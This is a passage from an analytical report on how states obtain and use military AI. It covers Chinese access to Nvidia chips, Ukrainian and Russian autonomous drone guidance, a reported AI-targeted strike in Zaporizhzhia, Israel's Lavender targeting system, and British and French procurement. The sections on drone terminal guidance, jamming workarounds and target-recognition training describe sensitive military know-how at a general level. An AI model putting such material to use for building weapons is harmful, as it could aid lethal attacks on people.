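The government also tries to steer companies towards Chinese chips. McFaul and Bresnick report official guidance to limit the use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more domestic chips to run their models. China already has rules for public AI services, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or threaten military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face restrictions abroad. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released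 models with weaker offensive cyber abilities.

### American chips and export controls

US export controls require a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China, and officials can refuse it. This limits how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, which in turn limits how large a model they can train and how many people can use it at once. The controls cannot take away a model that already exists, and they matter much less for software that runs on a drone's small computer.

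The US Commerce Department banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its policy by opening a way to license sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip. But Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) reports that Washington announced new restrictions on 16 November 2026. Arab 48's *تقرير أميركي* (2026) describes further measures that the US intends to impose, so some of the restrictions may not have taken effect yet.

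Both newspapers were covering the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission concluded that China is trying to evade the controls because chips from Huawei and Cambricon are still inferior to American ones. PLA documents support part of this conclusion. McFaul and Bresnick describe a military laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research with DeepSeek and Qwen, and a unit that wanted to rent Nvidia chips through a supercomputing provider. They found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The requests show demand, but they don't show how many of the chips arrived.

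Nvidia disputes that this matters. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, told Reuters that reusing small quantities of old chips enables nothing new, and that military use of restricted products would be impossible without support and maintenance. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips. Huang's security argument is plausible for a weapon that must work in a war with the United States, but much weaker for a laboratory that simulates weapons.

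Export controls are unlikely to stop a purchase of sixteen chips, given the scale of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. Arab 48 notes that Reuters also found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips. The controls can do more to slow the civilian companies whose models the PLA later adopts, which is the stronger of McFaul and Bresnick's two arguments for the controls. They published their arguments just before a House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the rules.

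### Doubts within China and replies to the accusations

Chinese military researchers have reported problems with AI models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The more compact V3 can run on these platforms but reasons less well, and it sometimes gives unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations found irregular delays, results that researchers could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

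More favourable claims also need checking. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional planning team. This does not show that the plans were any good. The National University of Defense Technology has published impressive test results for DeepSeek, and groups affiliated with the university have called for the army to adopt the model. A commander who reads only such papers could easily overestimate what the software can do.

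According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to compensate for perceived shortcomings among its officers. But inexperienced officers may be worse at recognising bad advice from a machine.

Corruption has reached the officials who buy the PLA's equipment. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery. He had earlier run the PLA's equipment development department. Bribes can put inferior products into service, and purges can make the remaining officials afraid to approve anything unusual or report that a project has failed. The CSET figures show no sign that the purges stopped small AI purchases, since the number of notices rose in 2024.

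The army is still working on basic requirements. It has rewritten more than 80% of its military glossary in the first revision since 2011, partly to add terms for drones and other unmanned systems, according to 72news.ru's *Китай переписал военный словарь для войн с дронами и ИИ* (2026). The newspaper *PLA Daily* wrote that machines must be able to read the standard terms. The Pentagon has a similar problem with its inconsistent supply records.

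Chinese officials describe this modernisation as a response to changes in warfare, citing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. They reject the American accusations about distillation, call Washington's policy AI "hegemonism", and argue that American firms do much the same. Moonshot denies using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. The Chinese foreign ministry and the PLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers.

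Supporters of DeepSeek within the PLA accept many of the technical criticisms and propose stronger verification, digital watermarks that make outputs traceable, and stricter access controls. Researchers at the Army Engineering University have begun to treat distillation as a threat to China's own models, and in January 2026 they proposed ways to hide information that a model's public answers would otherwise reveal.

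## How states at war build military AI

Ukraine, Russia, Israel, Turkey and Iran do not lead in frontier models, but much of their military AI is narrow software that does not need them. To train a program that recognises tanks, developers need pictures of real equipment, often half hidden by nets or smoke and filmed with the kind of camera a drone carries. Armies at war record such pictures every day. China's army has few of its own because it last fought a war in 1979, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Turkey belongs in this group mainly because its drones have been used in other countries' wars.

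### From combat footage to a software update

Ukraine's methods are the best documented. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

In 2022, volunteers who later became the Avengers team in Ukraine's defence ministry collected video from fixed cameras along main roads and used it to train software to spot Russian columns. When the Russians retreated from the north, their vehicles stopped moving freely along those roads, and the footage and models became much less useful. The team switched to drone video, in which the same vehicle may fill the picture or take up only a few pixels.

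Before a model can learn from such video, people have to mark each vehicle and name its type. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and companies helped, following common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. The Avengers also keep a separate set of test images, which show tanks in unusual colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Because no model has trained on these images, they give a fairer estimate of how often a model raises a false alarm.

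Developers then train small models on narrow selections of the data, such as footage from one type of camera at one altitude. The Avengers found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one large model. Small models also run well on the cheap chips in drones. Many developers save time by starting from free, open-source vision software.

The enemy then adapts with decoys, new camouflage or new jammers, and the developers have to collect fresh data and train again. Zvook, for example, is a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples of it, according to CSIS, and then updates every station remotely. An army without recent recordings cannot make this update, however much compute it has.

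### How a drone steers itself to the target

Modules such as TFL-1 provide terminal guidance, which means they fly a drone over the last stretch of its route after a pilot has chosen the target. This mainly solves problems with the pilot's radio link. Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that drown out the pilot's signal within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may deliver video two or three seconds late, and in that time a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

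CSIS describes how VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, works. The pilot enters a PIN code, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy, and flies toward the target area. If jamming breaks the link, a cruise-control mode holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the screen and locks on, after which the software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone toward it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to aim at thinner armour.

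A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder (2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*) that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI targeting software. His software can also recognise cars and motorcycles. The pilot still chooses the target, but when he places the marker from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts the aim to the vehicle by itself.

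NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's module that reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot locked on to a car that an employee was driving, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car. This is independent evidence that the module works against a moving target. But the company chose the place and the target, and NPR does not mention any jamming.

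Longer flights also need a substitute for satellite navigation, which both sides jam. A drone works out where it is by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite images, according to the defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

### What the hit rates are worth

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, and nobody has published a controlled test that supports them.

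Guidance software saves fewer drones when the pilot is already skilled. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30–50% range in 2024 for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate, which is about eight at 12% and between one and two at 75%. CSIS's claim that guided drones need one or two attempts instead of eight or nine is therefore roughly equivalent to saying that the hit rate rises from 12% to 75%. A pilot who already hits 40% of the time needs two or three drones without the software, so the saving is much smaller.

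Terminal guidance helps inexperienced pilots most. CSIS says soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training is valuable to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia and loses trained pilots.

A drone that hits its target also doesn't always destroy it. The guidance brings the drone within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point. Units with the new equipment may choose easier targets or fly in better weather, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

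Still, the software could be worth buying even if it performs much worse than its makers claim. If it adds 10% to the price of a drone, as the developers of TFL-1 say, and only doubles the hit rate, the cost of each hit falls by 45%.

### Numbers in service in 2026

Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it produced. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That would have meant about a million drones. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, which suggests the military had fallen well short of that goal.

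Ukraine used more than 10,000 American Hornet drones in the three months to early September, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The total is the largest specific figure for 2026, but it and the claim about AI both come from one unnamed defence source. The Hornet can fly more than 200 km. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to a group of ventures founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

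A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly autonomously, but he was describing drones that follow pre-programmed routes. A drone can do that without recognising anything, so his statement does not confirm the claim about AI targeting.

AI-guided interceptors, which destroy other drones in the air, were still less common. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that they had made dozens of successful attacks on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. The defence ministry says one Ukrainian developer can automate 95% of an interception, but this figure is not a success rate. The ministry also wants to put computer vision on every front-line drone, but has not published how many have it.

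Ukraine's official position is that a human must make every decision to strike. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report of an earlier test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers.

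Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, argues that further automation is necessary. He told NPR that if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waits for people, Ukraine will lose and be in no position to debate ethics. He sells such systems, but his argument depends on whether the machines' faster decisions are good enough, and the Russian experience casts doubt on that.

### How Ukraine shares data with companies

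A small drone company rarely has enough combat footage of its own. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for defence start-ups, therefore opened Dataroom, a service that runs on Palantir's software, on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). The armed forces, two ministries and a military intelligence institute helped create it. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

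Companies train and test their models inside a protected environment. Much of the data is ordinary and thermal images of enemy drones, taken in different weather and at different times of day, because the first priority is to intercept Shaheds. The Avengers have a similar arrangement for ground targets. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its camera and flying height, and train on it without receiving the rest of the collection.

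Foreign companies can use the Avengers' platform too. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May 2026, Fedorov said that partners could train on data from a real war and Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The data gives Ukraine something to offer countries and companies that have far more money. But a company that trains a model on Ukrainian footage learns something it can sell elsewhere, even if the footage never leaves the Dataroom.

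Palantir benefits from its work in Ukraine, where a small team in Kyiv adapts its products to the needs of the front. The Ukrainian military has used these products to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Ukraine therefore depends on a foreign company for part of its military planning, as it does on Starlink for communications.

Many companies have signed up, according to the ministry, but its figures do not include how many of the resulting models reached the front or worked there.

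### Russia's drones and the people who make them

Russia has less access to foreign researchers and chips than Ukraine does, and many of its technology workers left after the full-scale invasion. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia compensates by investing in narrow military uses. Examples include Glaz and Groza, programs that locate targets and calculate firing data, and ZOV Maps, which shows Russian units where they are. According to Grantland and colleagues, by 2025 Russia was also collecting video, flight data, strike results and data on individual operators' performance on a large scale. But Russian officials admitted they were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

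State-backed industry and volunteers both build drones for Russia. Russia makes its Geran attack drones, developed from Iran's Shahed, in a large factory in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan. Volunteer groups such as Sudoplatov have assembled small FPV drones for front-line units. A big factory can produce one design in large numbers, while volunteers can change a design quickly when soldiers complain.

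Ukrainian officials have found AI hardware in several Russian drone models. One is the V2U, a small attack drone that uses an Nvidia computer to identify targets without an operator, according to Vision of Humanity. The fixed-wing Molniya is cheaper and more common. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Ukrainian forces detect dozens of autonomous Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia every day. No independent source has confirmed his figure.

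### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Kramer (2026) reported their findings for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, even though people chose the petrol station.

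The investigators cite as evidence that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six that included the fatal drone sent no radio signals. The onboard computer was also unencrypted, so experts could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to prevent this kind of inspection.

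Independent evidence supports only some of this. Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A camera and a computer could also be used only for navigation, so the main evidence for autonomous targeting is the code, which Ukrainian officials examined. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute supports their conclusion and describes the drone as a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description suggests that simulated images can replace some combat footage.

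Dubow's title calls this the first killer AI drone. Bondar of CSIS, whom Kramer cites, said more cautiously that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. The reported test at Chasiv Yar, if it happened, was two years earlier.

The attack also gives little reason to think the technology is accurate, since the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, says that target recognition in Russia's long-range weapons produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement, according to OBOZ.UA (2026). By contrast, some experts argue that a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than an unguided bomb, but this is true only if it usually identifies targets correctly.

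### Jamming and adaptation over Kyiv

An attacker might accept such errors to get past jamming like Kyiv's. The city has two electronic defence systems, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control, according to Beskrestnov in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. On 2 December 2026 he said that Russia was now using autonomous guidance in its attacks on the capital. A drone that navigates by camera needs neither of the signals that the city jams. Beskrestnov said that some drones search for a target until they run out of fuel, while others may strike without identifying one precisely.

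Ukraine then has to shoot the drones down, and the missile systems that do this well are mostly foreign. Faster drones are harder to shoot down. Russia first used the jet-powered Geran-5 in January 2026, and Ukrainian intelligence puts its cruising speed at 450 to 600 km/h. Lee expects Russia to make more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

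### Imported chips

Russia's progress depends on parts made abroad. Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign electronic components in one Geran-5 drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Adevărul adds that the drone has a Chinese jet engine and an on-board computer based on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Ukrainian intelligence has also found an Nvidia Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed-type drone. It believes the Jetson recognises targets, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* offers no proof that it does.

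The Jetson Orin computer in the Molniyas costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told the Times that it sells the product to students, developers and start-ups, and not in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. Ukraine also uses the computer, according to CSIS, in the Vector reconnaissance drones that the German company Quantum Systems supplies. Governments can try to track shipments of large data-centre chips, but a pocket-sized part with thousands of civilian buyers is much harder to control.

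The evidence for imported parts is stronger than the evidence for what Russian software can do. Investigators can photograph a chip and ask its maker to identify it, but outsiders have to rely on Ukrainian officials' accounts of what the code contains.

### Turkey's exports and its autonomy

Turkey has sold armed drones more successfully than any other state in this group. In a 2024 count, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, credited Turkey with about two-thirds of the world's armed-drone sales since 2018. Its largest drone manufacturer, Baykar, reported exports of $1.8 billion for 2024. Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia have all used Baykar's TB2 drone in war.

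These sales show that foreign armies want affordable armed drones, but are weaker evidence of military AI. The TB2 can take off, fly a route and land by itself, but a crew on the ground watches the video, selects the target and fires.

The best-known claim of greater autonomy concerns the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied with Libya's government had used such weapons against retreating troops, and that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone that way. STM's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report is independent evidence that the drone was in Libya, but how it operated there remains uncertain.

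Baykar has since moved to jet aircraft. In November 2025 it announced that its unmanned Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile over the Black Sea. If the company's account is accurate, the aircraft's radar and missile work together on a test range, which is much simpler than a battle. The test does not show that software chose the target.

### What Iran has and what it claims

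Iran's drones are well documented. Investigators have examined the wreckage of Shahed-136s in Ukraine, and Russia has built the design under licence. The original version needs no AI, because it uses a satellite receiver and an autopilot to fly to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

*Beyond Missile Deterrence* (2026), a paper from the Abu Dhabi institute TRENDS Research & Advisory, makes the much more doubtful claim that many Iranian drones use AI to navigate and recognise targets. The paper describes no captured drone, observed test or recorded strike that would confirm this. Iranian officials have made similar claims, for instance about the Abu Mahdi naval missile in 2023. Both Iran and its Gulf rivals have reasons to make Iran's arsenal sound advanced.

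Ukraine recovered an Nvidia computer from an upgraded Shahed-type drone used in Russia's campaign. Russia has changed the Iranian design so much that parts found in its version, the Geran, may not be evidence of what Iran's own forces use. Iran competes in cheap long-range drones, but the claim that it also competes in military AI rests mostly on assertion.

### How Israel's systems recommend targets

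Israel's best-known military AI systems help intelligence officers make decisions. Habsora, or "The Gospel", recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as potential targets. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which quoted six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

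According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features those members shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for the same features, such as membership of a chat group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Commanders set the minimum score for a target, and lowering it produced more names without any new intelligence.

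Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Before the army approved its wide use, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct, the officers said. If the same rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people with little or no connection to an armed group would have been marked, though not necessarily killed. Staff checked the software's results against the army's own intelligence, which may also have been wrong.

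Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch some obvious mistakes, but it could not catch the one this kind of software is most likely to make, which is flagging a civilian who shares a militant's habits.

The Israeli army rejected this description and said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack meets international law and the army's own rules. The two accounts partly concern different things, since the army may require a careful review that officers under pressure do not carry out. The officers' accounts are credible because they agree with one another, but their figures are testimony, and no outside body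 has tested the software or published an error rate from the army's records.

Vision of Humanity repeats the figures of 37,000 people and 20 seconds. Such repetitions are common and add no evidence of their own.

### Israel's dependence on American cloud firms

Israel writes much of its targeting software itself but rents part of the computing power from American companies. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry. Google has said the contract is not directed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence services.

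Microsoft lost that competition but kept other military customers. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the 7 October 2023 attack. The figure, which came from internal company information, measures overall use and doesn't show how much of that use concerned targets.

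In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review found no evidence that Microsoft's products had harmed people in Gaza, but the company conceded that it could not see how customers used software on their own machines.

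Microsoft opened a second review and, on 25 September 2025, disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting in its business records, without reading the customer's data. The withdrawal is better established than most claims about Israeli military AI because the supplier confirmed key facts against its own commercial interest.

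The decision probably had little practical effect. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's European servers within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. An Israeli official said the decision did no operational damage. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate the company's handling of the recordings.

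Israel seems to have foreseen the risk of losing access when it negotiated Nimbus. According to documents that the same three outlets described in October 2025, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service. This clause limits the companies' control over how their cloud services are used, much as the Pentagon's all-lawful-purposes clause limits AI companies' control over their models. Microsoft had apparently made no such promise and could switch off services that ran on its own servers. Google and Amazon also own their servers, but they would have to breach a contract to cut Israel off.

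## How states without leading AI firms obtain military AI

Most states have no frontier AI firm and no recent war in which to collect data. They can obtain military AI in four ways: buy it from American companies, adapt open-weight models, sponsor a national firm, or pool money and demand with allies. Buying is usually the quickest way to get a capable system, but it gives the supplier the most control. Open-weight models are cheap and nobody can withdraw them, but the buyer needs its own engineers and usually gets a model somewhat behind the frontier. Sponsoring a national firm keeps control within the country but may cost more and produce worse systems. Pooling spreads the cost if the partners can agree on whose companies do the work. Many governments combine these approaches, and France has tried three since 2024.

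### Buying from American companies

Britain relies heavily on one American supplier, Palantir, whose software helps British forces make decisions, from strategy to live operations. On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million contract with the company, according to the ministry's procurement notice, *UK5* (2025). The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The Week's *Palantir’s growing influence on the British state* reports, citing the Financial Times, that it is worth about three times as much as the previous agreement, from 2022.

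The ministry did not invite other bids. It argued that only Palantir could license and fully support the existing system, and that a new supplier would have to rebuild the data architecture, get it accredited again at the required security levels and retrain staff. It said the change would also disrupt military operations and make it harder to work with allies who use Palantir. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told parliament that there was no reasonable alternative, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. These reasons are plausible, but they will be stronger in 2029, when more data and more trained staff will depend on the same software.

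The published contracts also understate the cost. Fakti's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts* cites a Financial Times analysis, which found that the ministry paid Palantir $375 million in the decade to March 2026, while its published contracts with the company totalled only $128 million. Part of the difference comes from at least one contract that the ministry kept secret for national security reasons. More than 80% of the money went to contracts that the ministry awarded without competition.

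Britain gets tools from Palantir that other armed forces already use in war. Under a partnership signed in September 2025, Palantir and the British military are to develop software for planning and targeting, some of it for a "Digital Targeting Web" that will link sensors, commanders and weapons. Palantir could invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and receive defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*.

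British civilian agencies have shown that leaving Palantir is possible, though it can take years. *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (Dark, 2026) describes a government system for housing Ukrainian refugees, which Palantir supplied for free in 2022. Within two years, the price had risen to more than £10 million. The housing ministry says it saved millions of pounds by replacing the system with its own. Dark campaigns against Palantir, and a housing database is much easier to replace than software on classified networks.

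The National Health Service is a closer comparison because many organisations depend on its large system. In November 2026 the government announced that its £330 million contract with Palantir would end in March 2029. It could have ended the contract two years earlier, but it plans to start looking for a supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take about 18 months, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. The defence contract ends in the same month. If the Ministry of Defence wants a real choice of supplier by then, it will probably have to start looking at about the same time as the health service, or sooner, because a replacement would also need security accreditation.

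NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025 for its operational headquarters and did not disclose the price. Allies that use the same software can exchange data more easily, but each new customer makes it harder for the others to leave Palantir. Britain cited compatibility with NATO as one of its reasons for staying with the company.

### Adapting open-weight models

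France's armed forces ministry has built GenIAl, a service similar to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, without buying a closed model. GenIAl opened in December 2024 and offers a chatbot, translation and document summaries. It runs open-weight models on the ministry's own computers, and the ministry regularly replaces the models with newer ones. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100,000 users, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*.

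The ministry used its own staff to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. It has to pay for engineers and servers, but no foreign company can suspend the service or read what users type. GenIAl is used for general and administrative work, where a slightly weaker model does little harm. Its success does not mean that the same approach would work for cyber defence or intelligence analysis, where the newest models may have a larger advantage.

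Poorer states have fewer alternatives. Bego lists Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam among the countries with more limited strategies, such as adopting cheap open-source AI and mixing American, Chinese and other products. A state that uses several suppliers is less exposed to any one of them. However, Gupta points out that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that the suppliers of frontier models are all in one or two countries anyway.

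### Sponsoring a national firm

For more demanding work, France has turned to Mistral AI, a company founded in Paris in 2023 that trains large language models. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with it on 16 December 2025. The agreement lasts three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. The armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission can use Mistral's models, software and engineers. Mistral will run its models on French infrastructure and fine-tune them on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

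Possible uses include transcribing speech, translating, analysing documents and improving the ministry's own models. Mistral can test its products on real military tasks. The ministry and the company have not said whether Mistral's closed models will also run on GenIAl.

Private companies also support Mistral, so France does not have to sustain it alone. The Dutch machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company in 2025 and cited European strategic autonomy as a reason. Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral on aeronautics in May 2026 and extended their cooperation to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Civilian revenue pays for models that the armed forces ministry can then adapt, much as in the United States but on a smaller scale.

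The main risk is that the national firm falls behind and the ministry has to choose between a weaker French model and a better foreign one. Bego expects more governments to pay a "sovereignty premium", accepting a more expensive or less mature product because they trust the supplier's home state. She cites the European satellite operator Eutelsat, whose order book grew in 2025 although its network is less developed than SpaceX's Starlink. Customers can often tolerate a slower satellite link, but they might be less willing to accept a model that misses an intrusion in a military network.

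A domestic supplier can also become hard to replace. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported in November that, to avoid this, France's arms procurement agency is reviewing its standard contract clauses to require open architectures. These would let the armed forces connect AI from start-ups or the ministry's own AI agency to equipment they buy from other suppliers. If the new clauses work, France could change a system's AI without replacing the whole system. Britain says it cannot do this with Palantir.

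Germany's best-known military AI company, Helsing, makes drones and writes software for weapons. In 2023 Germany chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to supply AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet. Sponsoring such a company costs a government much less than sponsoring a developer of frontier models, because software that classifies radar signals does not need a huge data centre. Private investors have also paid for much of Helsing's growth. Its co-founder Torsten Reil argues that Europe should own such systems so that it can decide for itself how much autonomy they have. He has an obvious commercial interest, but his point is sound, because a buyer that cannot change a weapon's software also cannot change the limits on what the weapon does without a human.

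The United Arab Emirates owns much of its military AI industry. EDGE, a state-owned arms group, makes drones and guided weapons. G42, a company chaired by the country's national security adviser, builds data centres and AI models. These companies are still subject to American influence. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The American and Emirati governments both supported the arrangement.

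South Korea can draw on large industrial groups and an advanced technology sector. By 2023, its government was spending more than $3 billion a year on AI, according to *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025), a policy paper for an international commission on military AI. Bego describes the government cooperating closely with the industrial groups and steering them into arms production. Companies first took part mainly for patriotic reasons, but growing exports now also give them a commercial reason. In the country's $75 billion sovereign AI programme, developers of a national model lease Nvidia chips from Korean cloud providers.

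India has done more on specifically military projects. Soliman reports that it published a list of 75 priority projects for AI in defence in 2022, and that by 2023 its army had deployed more than 140 AI-based surveillance systems along the borders with China and Pakistan. The government also finances start-ups through a programme called Innovations for Defence Excellence. Its civilian IndiaAI Mission has installed more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train models, and all of them are foreign.

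Accounts differ on how well India's technology performed in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Gupta says the conflict demonstrated India's AI-assisted targeting, while Bego writes that observers thought India's high-tech equipment had underperformed. Both may be right, because Bego's source is about the weaknesses of India's air force, and good targeting software cannot make up for lost aircraft.

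Japan is at an earlier stage. It subsidises domestic cloud providers and made research with both civilian and military uses a priority in 2026. These policies may lead to military AI later, but they are not evidence that Japan's forces already use much of it.

### Pooling with allies

No middle power can easily pay for frontier models alone. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build their own for around $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 30% of what the European Union's members spent on defence in 2025. A large coalition could afford this, but it would have to draw on the same budgets that fund tanks, aircraft and salaries.

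Some proposals also call for states to share parts of the work. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to build AI infrastructure together and warns that they have only a short time to pull ahead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding commitments to buy from each other's suppliers. The suppliers could then borrow against the promised revenue and learn from how their customers use the products. Orders from a single French ministry may be too small for this, but combined orders from ten ministries might be enough.

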